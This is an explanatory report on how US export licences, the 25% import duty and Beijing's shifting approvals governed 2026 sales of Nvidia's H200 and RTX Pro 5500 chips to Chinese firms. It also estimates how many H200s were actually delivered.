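# China's approvals of Nvidia chips in 2026: the H200 and the RTX Pro 5500

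## Which permissions does an Nvidia chip need before it reaches a Chinese company?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the processors that run large AI models. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, and more recently the Chinese government has begun to decide which of the remaining chips Chinese companies may buy. In 2026 these decisions mainly concerned two products. The H200 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which the US government opened to approved Chinese buyers in December 2025. The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation graphics card from the newer Blackwell generation, introduced in September 2026, which Chinese firms want to use in servers.

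Beijing approved purchases of the H200 several times and Washington issued export licences for it, but by May 2026 no Chinese buyer had received the chip. Licence records that a US House committee released in November cover more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips meant for China, and according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". A chip can be approved several times and still not arrive, because each approval covers only one step and someone else controls the next.

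### The steps from permission to delivery

A sale goes through six steps, roughly in this order, although companies often prepare a later step while an earlier one is still open.

1. US export status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need an export licence. A chip below its thresholds needs none. For a chip above them, the seller needs a licence that names the buyer and usually sets a maximum number.
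2. Chinese import permission. Officials in Beijing decide whether a company may buy a foreign chip or bring it into the mainland, and they may tell the company in writing or informally. Word can come in stages: a signal that officials intend to approve, then an in-principle approval that lets the company prepare an order, then the final permission.
3. A firm order. The Chinese company decides how many chips it will commit to buying, on the terms that Nvidia offers.
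4. Allocation of supply. Nvidia decides how much of its limited production goes to which customers.
5. Customs clearance. Customs officers release the goods or hold them. An H200 has to clear customs twice, because US rules send it through the United States first.
6. Delivery. The buyer physically receives the chips, in mainland China or in Hong Kong. Chips in Hong Kong still have a customs border to cross before they reach a data centre on the mainland.

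No step obliges anyone to take the next one. A US licence lets Nvidia ship chips but doesn't require Chinese companies to order them, and Beijing's permission doesn't ensure that Nvidia has enough to sell. The fourth step is easy to overlook because no government controls it, but it can stop a sale just as a government refusal can. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Nvidia had told customers it could not guarantee to fill their orders for the RTX Pro 5500. The title of a later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, suggests how large the shortfall may be.

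### What Washington requires for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social, his social network, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The German broadcaster DW quoted his post: "25% will be paid to the United States of America". Trump added that President Xi Jinping had responded positively. The announcement did not settle whether Chinese companies would be free to buy the chip. Beijing had told them not to use US technology, and Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) noted that the decision might not lead to new sales.

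Five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the post into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then officials had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they refused unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. The new rule replaced this with case-by-case review, in which officials have no default answer but can still refuse. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, argued in a BIS press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

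Case-by-case review is open only to chips below two ceilings. One is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. The other is a "total processing performance", or TPP, of 21,000. TPP multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

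So a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia lists the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, and at 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth. It passes on both counts with room to spare. (The ceilings also leave room for the MI325X, a stronger chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.)

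An applicant must then certify several things, some of which concern the American market. There must be enough of the product in the United States that no US customer waits longer because of the export. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. For each product, the total processing performance exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers since launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau under this cap, however many buyers held licences.

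Other certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the physical security of the site that will house them, and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, as Alibaba does, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials want a list of the intended remote users located or headquartered in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A cloud company must also promise not to give model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to any user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

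Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States, run the tests there, have no financial stake in any party to the deal, and not be under Chinese control. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another qualified one.

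An applicant that has not yet filed its certifications still gets case-by-case review if it commits to filing them before export. BIS can therefore approve a licence before the testing is done, and perhaps before the chips are available. This helps to explain how a record can be marked "Approved, not shipped" even if no one has broken a commitment.

The rule is also narrower than it first looks. As Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) stressed, the softer review covers only exports from the United States. If Nvidia asked to send an H200 to China directly from another country, officials would still presume denial. They would do the same for a Chinese company's data centre outside China, so that an H200 for ByteDance in Beijing had better prospects than one for ByteDance in Malaysia. (In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls on overseas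 data centres further, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).)

### How the 25% charge works

The government collects the 25% as a duty on chips that enter the United States, and it does not appear in the BIS rule. Trump signed the proclamation imposing the duty on 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect. A law-firm analysis on JD Supra treated the two as parts of one policy going back to the December announcement. The government probably used an import duty to charge for exports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, though the reason given in the proclamation is that the country depends too heavily on foreign chips.

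TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan. To reach China with a licence, the chip must first go to the United States, where the importer pays a duty of 25% of its value. The duty on a chip with a declared value of $30,000 would be $7,500. A laboratory must also test a sample of the shipment before the chips can leave for China.

The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) describes two narrow performance bands without naming the H200. The first covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, and the H200 falls within it. The second fits AMD's MI325X. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) names both chips.

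The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, research, repairs, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, so the chips most clearly subject to the duty are those in transit to China. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund US customs normally gives on goods that leave the country again. BIS requires the laboratory tests to take place inside US customs territory, which on a plain reading also prevents importers from avoiding the duty by keeping the chips in a foreign trade zone, a bonded area that counts as outside that territory, and exporting them from there.

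### The two chips compared

The H200 and the RTX Pro 5500 are different kinds of product, which explains much of how each government treats them. The H200 figures are Nvidia's own and describe the version for large servers. Most of the RTX Pro 5500 figures come from Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, who found them on a product page that Nvidia had published without a press release.

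| | H200 | RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 141 GB of HBM3e | 84 GB of GDDR7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | 600 watts |
| Links between chips | NVLink, 900 GB/s | No NVLink; PCI Express slot, about 128 GB/s |
| Intended use | Training and running AI models in data centres | AI, simulation and graphics on workstations |

HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other right beside the processor. GDDR7, the ordinary memory of graphics cards, is cheaper and slower. Memory speed matters a good deal for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, because the processor has to read through the model's weights for each new piece of text it produces. If the weights fill 70 GB, the RTX Pro 5500 needs about 50 milliseconds to read them once, which limits it to about 20 pieces of text per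 second for a single user. The H200 needs under 15 milliseconds and can produce nearly 70 per second. Operators can narrow this gap, but not eliminate it, by serving many users with each read.

Links between chips matter most for training. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, and NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, carries about seven times as much data as a PCI Express slot. Without NVLink, a big cluster of RTX Pro 5500s would spend much of its time waiting for data. Slow links do less harm to inference with models that fit on one card or a few. Stan reported that the Chinese buyers had told Reuters' sources they planned to use the cards mainly for inference.

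### Why the RTX Pro 5500 is called export-compliant

Stan described the RTX Pro 5500 as an export-compliant workstation card, unlike the B300, a Blackwell data-centre chip that US controls bar from China. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* went further and called it "fully compliant" with the US restrictions. This seems to mean that the card stays below every threshold at which a seller would need a licence. There are two thresholds to check, and the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

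The first is memory bandwidth. The Commerce Department set a limit in letters to chipmakers in April 2025, when it stopped sales of the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Press reports that year put the limit at 1,400 GB/s. The BIS rule of January 2026 does not contain that number. The RTX Pro 5500 has a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under that limit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

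The memory's speed is further evidence of this. Bandwidth depends on how many bits the memory can move at once (the width of its "bus") and how fast it moves them. PNY, which makes cards with Nvidia, lists a 416-bit bus for the RTX Pro 5500, though Lilly suspected this was a typo for 448. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, moves 28 gigabits per second over each bit of its bus. At that speed, a 416-bit bus would carry 416 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,456 GB/s, and a 448-bit bus would carry 1,568 GB/s. Both exceed the limit of 1,400 GB/s, so Nvidia runs the memory more slowly than in the RTX 5090, by just enough to stay under it.

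Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* noted that Nvidia had made only one earlier card with 84 GB of memory, the RTX Pro 6000D, which it sold exclusively in China. Press reports in 2025 put that card's bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s, the same as the new card's. Nvidia had cut down the 6000D to satisfy US rules, and it appears to have done the same with the new card.

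It is unclear whether the RTX Pro 5500's processing performance is high enough to require a US licence. Since 2023 the US control list has required one for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The RTX 5090 exceeds that threshold. Nvidia advertises it at 3,352 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, but that figure counts a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the official formula does not allow. Without the shortcut the figure is 1,676, and multiplying it by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 6,700. The RTX Pro 5500 has the same silicon and the same 21,760 cores, so if it also runs at the same speed, it needs a licence.

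The RTX Pro 5500 may not run at the same speed as the RTX 5090. Nvidia once sold a gaming card in China, the RTX 5090 D, that had all 21,760 cores but an advertised rate held down to 2,375 trillion operations per second. That gave it a TPP of 4,750, just inside the limit. A card passes if its advertised rate is below 2,400 trillion and fails if it is above, regardless of how many cores it has. Tom's Hardware expected the RTX Pro 5500 to perform about as well as the RTX 5090, but their graphics performance could be similar even if Nvidia had throttled the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses and that the TPP formula measures.

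The control list also has extra tests for chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, and a powerful chip can fail them even if its TPP is well under 4,800. A workstation card does not face these tests, even if Chinese buyers install it in servers, because the tests depend on how Nvidia designs and markets the product.

If the RTX Pro 5500 did need a licence, it might not qualify for case-by-case review. Its figures are far below the two ceilings, but the summary of the January rule limits that review to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the card appeared eight months later. The certifications do not repeat this condition, so it might be open to dispute. The cap of half of US sales would also severely limit shipments of a product that had only just gone on sale.

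Before November 2026 the Commerce Department had made no public statement confirming that the RTX Pro 5500 could go to China without a licence. The label "export-compliant" rested on press reports and on Nvidia's willingness to take orders. Nvidia knows the card's TPP and has a great deal to lose from an illegal export, so its willingness is decent evidence, though not an official ruling.

If the label is right, the RTX Pro 5500 has to clear far fewer steps than the H200. Nvidia does not have to use an American laboratory, provide a list of the buyer's customers or route the card through the United States. Even if the card did pass through the United States, the 25% duty would not apply, because its memory bandwidth is far below both bands in the proclamation. The main government decision left is Beijing's.

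### Who decides in Beijing

At least four Chinese bodies have intervened in purchases of Nvidia chips, and their responsibilities overlap.

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the industry ministry, oversees the technology industry; in September 2026 it asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms for their purchasing plans for the RTX Pro 5500, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).
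- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, steers large investments and had a hand in the conditions for buying the H200.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handles data security and told companies in 2025 to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D.
- The General Administration of Customs controls the border, and its officers can stop a chip that another part of the government has allowed a company to buy.

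## What did Beijing approve when it approved the H200?

Chinese officials began considering the H200 two days after Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025. By August 2026 they had asked companies how many chips they wanted, told them to stop ordering, let them prepare orders, approved purchases on conditions, discouraged purchases again, and let in a small number of chips. Nearly all the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* or The Information, an American technology news site. The Chinese ministries did not answer reporters' questions. Headline writers used the word "approve" for several of these decisions, although the decisions differed considerably in what they allowed companies to do.

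### From emergency meetings to a block at customs

On Wednesday 10 December officials called in Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, three of China's largest internet companies, and asked them to estimate their demand for the H200. Liu's *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*, in The Information, first reported the meetings, and Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases* gives the date. By the end of the month, without waiting for Beijing's decision, Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, Reuters' sources said, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

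In the first days of January, the Chinese government asked some companies to stop ordering H200s. *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that officials worried firms would stockpile American chips before the government had decided. The request looked temporary at that point. *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* (The Decoder, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 8 January that Beijing might approve imports for commercial use within the quarter, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips.

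The following week the instructions became much stricter. On Tuesday 13 January officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. The same week customs authorities told customs agents, who clear goods for importers, that the chip was not permitted to enter China. Reuters reported both instructions in a story that The Standard ran as *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. One of its sources called the wording "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the measures would last, and Reuters could not find out whether they covered existing orders.

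The instruction to companies made an exception for "necessary" purchases, but officials did not define the word. The Information took this to mean special circumstances such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Reuters' sources described no exception in the instruction to customs agents, although officials were discussing exemptions for research and universities. So when the BIS rule opened a way to export the H200 from the United States on 15 January, the chip still could not enter China.

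### Two approvals in one week

The first report of an approval came on Friday 23 January, ten days after the summons. Bloomberg reported that regulators had recently given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in-principle approval, in a story that Advisor Perspectives republished as *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*. The companies could now move to the next stage of preparing a purchase and discuss specifics such as how many chips they would need, but they could not yet import any. Bloomberg judged that formal approval of imports was close.

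Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, arrived in Shanghai the same day for the company's annual staff celebrations. On Wednesday 28 January Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the three companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, with other firms queuing for later rounds. One source said officials had given the approvals during Huang's visit that week, which places them between Monday 26 January and the publication of the report. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) said that evening that China had allowed purchases of the chip for the first time.

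Four people told Reuters about the approval, which is good sourcing for a decision of this kind. The Standard ran the story as *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, but the headline left out that officials were granting approvals only with conditions, which they had not yet decided. It also left out that a fifth source said the licences were too restrictive, so customers were not turning them into purchase orders. It is odd for terms to be both undecided and too restrictive, but the companies may have seen a draft.

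DeepSeek, the Chinese AI start-up, got a separate approval, which Reuters reported on 30 January without giving a number of chips. The Reuters story, which The Standard ran as *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, is also the best account of who had decided what. The industry ministry and the Ministry of Commerce had approved purchases by all four companies, but one of the story's two sources said the planning commission was still working out the conditions.

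Huang told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that Nvidia had not been told of the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. His account is consistent with Reuters' report, since officials were dealing with the buyers and had no need to inform Nvidia. But it suggests that no buyer had yet come to Nvidia with a usable permission. Reuters later described the January decisions as "preliminary approval", and MERICS, a German institute that researches China, describes them as approval to order about 400,000 chips.

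### The March approval and the spring retreat

Seven weeks later, a second round of approvals seemed to settle the question. "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200," Huang told reporters in San Jose on 17 March, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). He added that Nvidia had purchase orders and was restarting production. Huang did not say in that remark which government had issued the licences, but CNBC reported that he had told it Nvidia had clearance from both the US and China. A person familiar with the situation also told Reuters that Beijing had now granted licences for many customers.

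Nvidia was now announcing an approval, but a person at a Chinese company told Reuters they did not know whether the government had given final approval. They knew only that Nvidia had told the company it could now place orders, according to LexisNexis' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says*. In January, the buyers reportedly had an approval that Nvidia had not heard about.

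On 22 April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate hearing that China's central government had not yet let the companies buy the chips, according to a Reuters report published in The Standard as *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. This conflicted so plainly with Huang's statement that Chris Coons, a senator who had questioned Lutnick, wrote to Lutnick on 5 May to ask for clearer answers (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

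Huang had an interest in showing that sales were near, and Lutnick in placing the delay in Beijing. Nvidia's statements to investors are probably a better guide, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads them. In late February Nvidia said it did not know whether China would allow any imports. In May its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said, "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country," and left sales of these chips in China out of the company's forecast. If Beijing had firmly approved imports in March, Nvidia would probably have stopped saying this by May. The March approval most likely let companies place orders without settling whether the chips could be imported, though officials may have granted more and then withdrawn it.

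Beijing did discourage purchases at some point that spring. On 14 May Reuters, citing one source, reported that Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (carried by Aaj TV as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). The guidance's wording, its date and the body that gave it are not publicly known. It most likely came between 17 March, when Huang said he had orders, and mid-May. If Lutnick was describing its effects, it came before 22 April. Another source told Reuters that pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or vet them tightly.

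Officials can give informal guidance of this kind without cancelling anything, so a company can keep its January or March approval and still understand that it should not use it. Trump's remarks on the flight home from Beijing on 15 May suggest that the American side heard no formal refusal either. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he first told reporters that the H200 had not come up in his talks with Xi, then said that it had, and that the Chinese "chose not to" take the chip because they wanted to develop their own.

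### July: a promise of permission

On 8 July, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a limited number of H200s. Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would get permission. A day later, Feng (2026) confirmed the plan in *Game-changer?*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, citing the newspaper's own source.

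Officials said they intended to approve H200 imports, but companies still had to apply, although some coverage treated the statement as permission to import. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Bloomberg's summary in The Straits Times, added that the government was still deciding how many chips to allow and that the total might be under 200,000. *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, declined to call the deal final until money and chips changed hands.

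The Information also wrote that Beijing "had not yet given local companies permission to buy the chips". Taken literally, that contradicts what Reuters had reported in January and again in March. According to The Information, a total of under 200,000 was less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year, so they had requested more than 400,000. Reuters had reported the same number as approved in January. The January figure may therefore have been the companies' own request, which two ministries accepted subject to terms that the planning commission never settled. That would reconcile the reports.

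On 14 July, less than a week after the earlier July report, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Standard that Chinese cloud companies were telling partners and clients they might soon be able to get H200s.

### August: small batches in, most chips in Hong Kong

On 18 August the *Financial Times*, citing two sources, reported that Beijing had let small batches of H200s into the mainland. It said ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in recent weeks, and a few other companies could soon get similar amounts. Reuters, summarising the story in *The Standard*, could not immediately verify it.

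The same *Financial Times* report said that Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, and that Beijing wanted most of these to stay outside the mainland. (Reuters had put the American limit at 75,000 per customer in May, and The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* found no record of a change.) Regulators told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there.

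The instruction was to keep most of the chips off the mainland, and regulators had said companies could put them in Hong Kong. Later coverage often shortened this to an instruction to put the chips in Hong Kong. For a company that wants computing power, the difference between Hong Kong and the mainland is smaller than it sounds, because engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can use a Hong Kong data centre over a network connection.

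Finding space and electricity for the chips in Hong Kong is difficult. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) put the territory's installed data-centre capacity at about 581 megawatts. If ByteDance and Tencent each bought the remaining 90,000 chips that the *Financial Times*' figure would allow, those 180,000 chips would draw 126 megawatts at 700 watts apiece. That is more than a fifth of that capacity, before counting cooling or the rest of the servers. One person told the *Financial Times* that the situation was "a dilemma" because all the companies needed H200s but were having trouble putting them to work in Hong Kong.

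In the week before the report, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could again order products containing the H200. Each purchase would still need its own approval from the planning commission, according to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026), and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also described approval as case by case. A customer could therefore place an order with Lenovo in August without having permission to receive it.

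### The conditions

From December onwards, nearly every report of an approval mentioned conditions, but most of these were proposals or plans. The table shows the furthest stage each condition is known to have reached.

| Condition | First reported | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Chinese chips alongside the H200 | December 2025 | Under discussion; no amount set |
| No sales to the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned firms | January 2026 | Planned |
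| State how many chips the company needs, and why | December 2025, as a possibility | Required of applicants in July |
| Use the chips only for training, and only on public data | July 2026 | Planned; unconfirmed for the August batches |
| Total across all companies, perhaps under 200,000 | July 2026 | Undecided in July |
| Planning commission approves each purchase | August 2026 | In force |
| Most chips stay outside the mainland | August 2026 | In force, according to the *Financial Times* |

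Someone proposed at the December meetings that each H200 purchase should come with a set ratio of Chinese chips, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ, an American radio station. At a ratio of one to one, a company that wanted 50,000 H200s would also have had to buy 50,000 Chinese processors. By 23 January, Bloomberg's sources were saying that officials would "encourage" companies to buy a certain amount of domestic chips as a condition of approval, but had set no number. The reported July terms contained no ratio.

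Under the July plan, companies would instead train models on the H200 and use Chinese processors, such as Huawei's, for inference, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026). This protects Chinese chipmakers more directly than a ratio would, since it reserves inference for them. Officials also wanted the H200s to process public data and not, for instance, Chinese customers' information, because they worried about the security of American hardware. A model that answers the public's questions handles customers' information, so the data rule alone would keep the H200 out of much commercial inference. Nothing in the chip enforces either limit, so officials would have to rely on inspections or on the companies' word.

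The requirement that buyers prove they need the chips moved furthest from idea to practice. In December Tom's Hardware relayed a report that buyers might have to explain why domestic chips could not meet their needs. In January officials told companies to buy only when necessary, without saying what that meant. By July a company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, including why Chinese chips would not do. This condition also gives officials the most discretion, because they can accept an explanation for 10,000 chips and reject the same one for 100,000.

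### Three kinds of approval

Between January and August, "approval" of the H200 referred to at least three different acts.

- **Leave to prepare an order.** Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had this by 23 January. They could work out quantities and talk to officials about them, but had no permission to buy.
- **A conditional licence.** The same three companies got this between 26 and 28 January, for more than 400,000 chips in all, and Reuters reported DeepSeek's on 30 January. It accepted the purchase in principle and left the terms to the planning commission. The March approvals probably belong here too, although the evidence for them is thinner.
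- **Leave to bring a set batch into the mainland.** ByteDance and Tencent had this by August, for about 10,000 chips each.

A company with either of the January approvals could still have its chips stopped at customs. Permission to import a batch removed that obstacle only for the chips in the batch. It covered about 20,000 chips across the two companies, roughly a twentieth of the number Reuters had reported as approved in January.

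## How many H200 chips were delivered?

Nvidia had probably sold between 60,000 and 120,000 H200s to Chinese buyers by late October 2026, judging by its revenue figures. According to press reports, only a few tens of thousands are in mainland China. Most of the others are probably in Hong Kong. Neither government has published a count, and Nvidia reports its sales in dollars, so any total in chips is an estimate.

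| Date (2026) | Who gave the count | H200s delivered | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Reuters | None | Mainland and Hong Kong |
| 14 July | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | "Very few" | Mainland and Hong Kong |
| 18 August | *Financial Times* | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent | Mainland |
| 6 November | Reuters | About 10,000 each to "several" internet companies | Probably the mainland |
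| 17 November | Nvidia | $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October | "China" |

### From no chips to tens of thousands

Kessler was the only official to describe the deliveries in public. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place" and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By "equivalents" he presumably meant AMD's rival chips, so the number of H200s may have been even smaller. His count included Hong Kong, which US export rules have treated as part of China since 2020.

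Kessler gave no number. He had a reason to play the shipments down, since his bureau had issued the licences and he was answering to lawmakers for them. A few thousand chips could also seem trivial compared with the hundreds of thousands licensed. His testimony is more useful for dating the first shipment. Reuters had found no deliveries by 14 May, so the first chips must have left for China or Hong Kong in the two months before he spoke.

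The first shipment came between three and a half and five and a half months after 28 January, when Reuters reported Beijing's first conditional licences. The *Financial Times* reported on 18 August that ByteDance and Tencent had received chips in the mainland "in recent weeks". If that is right, they waited about six months from the first licences and about eight months from Trump's announcement in December 2025.

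Some later coverage left out the August deliveries. In late September, reports on the RTX Pro 5500 correctly said that no H200 had reached China by May, but they didn't mention the roughly 20,000 chips that had arrived since. A reader could easily have concluded that Beijing's approvals of the H200 had led to no deliveries.

More chips arrived in the autumn. One person told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the past few months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Reuters did not name the companies or say how many there were, but ByteDance and Tencent are presumably among them. If there were three to five companies, they obtained about 30,000 to 50,000 chips in total. This is the best available estimate for the mainland, though it depends on one source and on what that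 source meant by "several".

Chips that came in unofficially would add to the total. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many. Prices suggest that this supply fell well short of demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources.

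### Who held American licences, and for how many chips

Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. A July Reuters report carried by The Standard, citing documents and two sources, also named ZTE Kangxun Telecom, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the server maker Maginfra. A subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft had also received clearance, but for AMD chips.

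DeepSeek does not appear in Reuters' summaries of the list, although Beijing had conditionally approved its purchase of H200s in January. If DeepSeek had no American licence, Nvidia could not legally have supplied it, even with Beijing's approval.

Some coverage says seven firms were licensed, rather than the ten Reuters counted in May. Seven may be an earlier count, or it may exclude the electronics distributors that Reuters says also held licences. The true number could also be higher than ten, because it is unclear whether Reuters' count included ZTE's unit and Maginfra.

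The reports also differ on each firm's limit. Reuters put it at 75,000 chips in May, and the *Financial Times* put it at 100,000 in August. Reuters repeated the higher figure in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington may have raised the limit between May and August.

The House committee's licence records, which cover about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, offer a rough check.

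- Ten firms at 75,000 chips each would make 750,000, which leaves room in the total for AMD's chips.
- Ten firms at 100,000 each would make a million, which is more than the records contain.
- Seven firms at 100,000 each would make 700,000, which also fits.

So unless the records are incomplete, 100,000 was not the limit for ten firms. The limits may have varied by buyer, and the *Financial Times*' sources may have been describing only the largest, in which case both newspapers would be right.

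ByteDance and Tencent had used little of their limit by August, whichever limit applied. Together, their 20,000 chips were 10% of what they could buy at 100,000 each, or 13% at 75,000 each. They were 5% of the number Beijing approved in January, but that approval also covered Alibaba, which had no reported delivery by August.

### What Nvidia's results add

Nvidia's quarterly results can be used to check the anonymous sources' claims. Its financial year runs ahead of the calendar, so the quarter that ended in October 2026 is the third quarter of "fiscal 2027". The last column of the table assumes a price of $27,000 per chip, the price Chinese firms had reportedly agreed to in December 2025.

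| Quarter ending (2026) | Data-centre revenue | H200 sales to China | Chips at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | $75.2 billion | None, if Reuters' May report is right | 0 |
| 26 July | $89.0 billion | Reportedly under 1%, so less than $0.89 billion | Fewer than 33,000 |
| 25 October | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion, or 2.2% | About 89,000 |

The April revenue comes from Fortune (2026), and the July and October revenue from the earnings releases of Nvidia (2026).

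In August Nvidia reportedly said its H200 sales to China were under 1% of data-centre revenue, which is consistent with the *Financial Times*' count. At $27,000 each, 20,000 chips would have brought in $540 million, or about 0.6% of data-centre revenue for the quarter to July. Some of those chips were probably sold after the quarter ended on 26 July, which would make the share lower.

The next quarter's sales were far larger than press reports of deliveries suggested. Kress, by then also Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The 20,000 chips from August would account for less than 25% of that, even if all of them counted toward that quarter's sales.

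The number of chips that $2.4 billion bought depends on the price, which Nvidia has not published. If Nvidia added the 25% US import duty to the $27,000, each chip cost $33,750 and the total was about 71,000 chips. At $40,000 each, the total was 60,000. A price of $40,000 is probably near the top of the plausible range, because a year earlier a complete eight-chip server sold in mainland China for about $300,000, or under $40,000 per chip. "Hopper" also includes the cheaper H20, and any H20s in the $2.4 billion would reduce the number of H200s.

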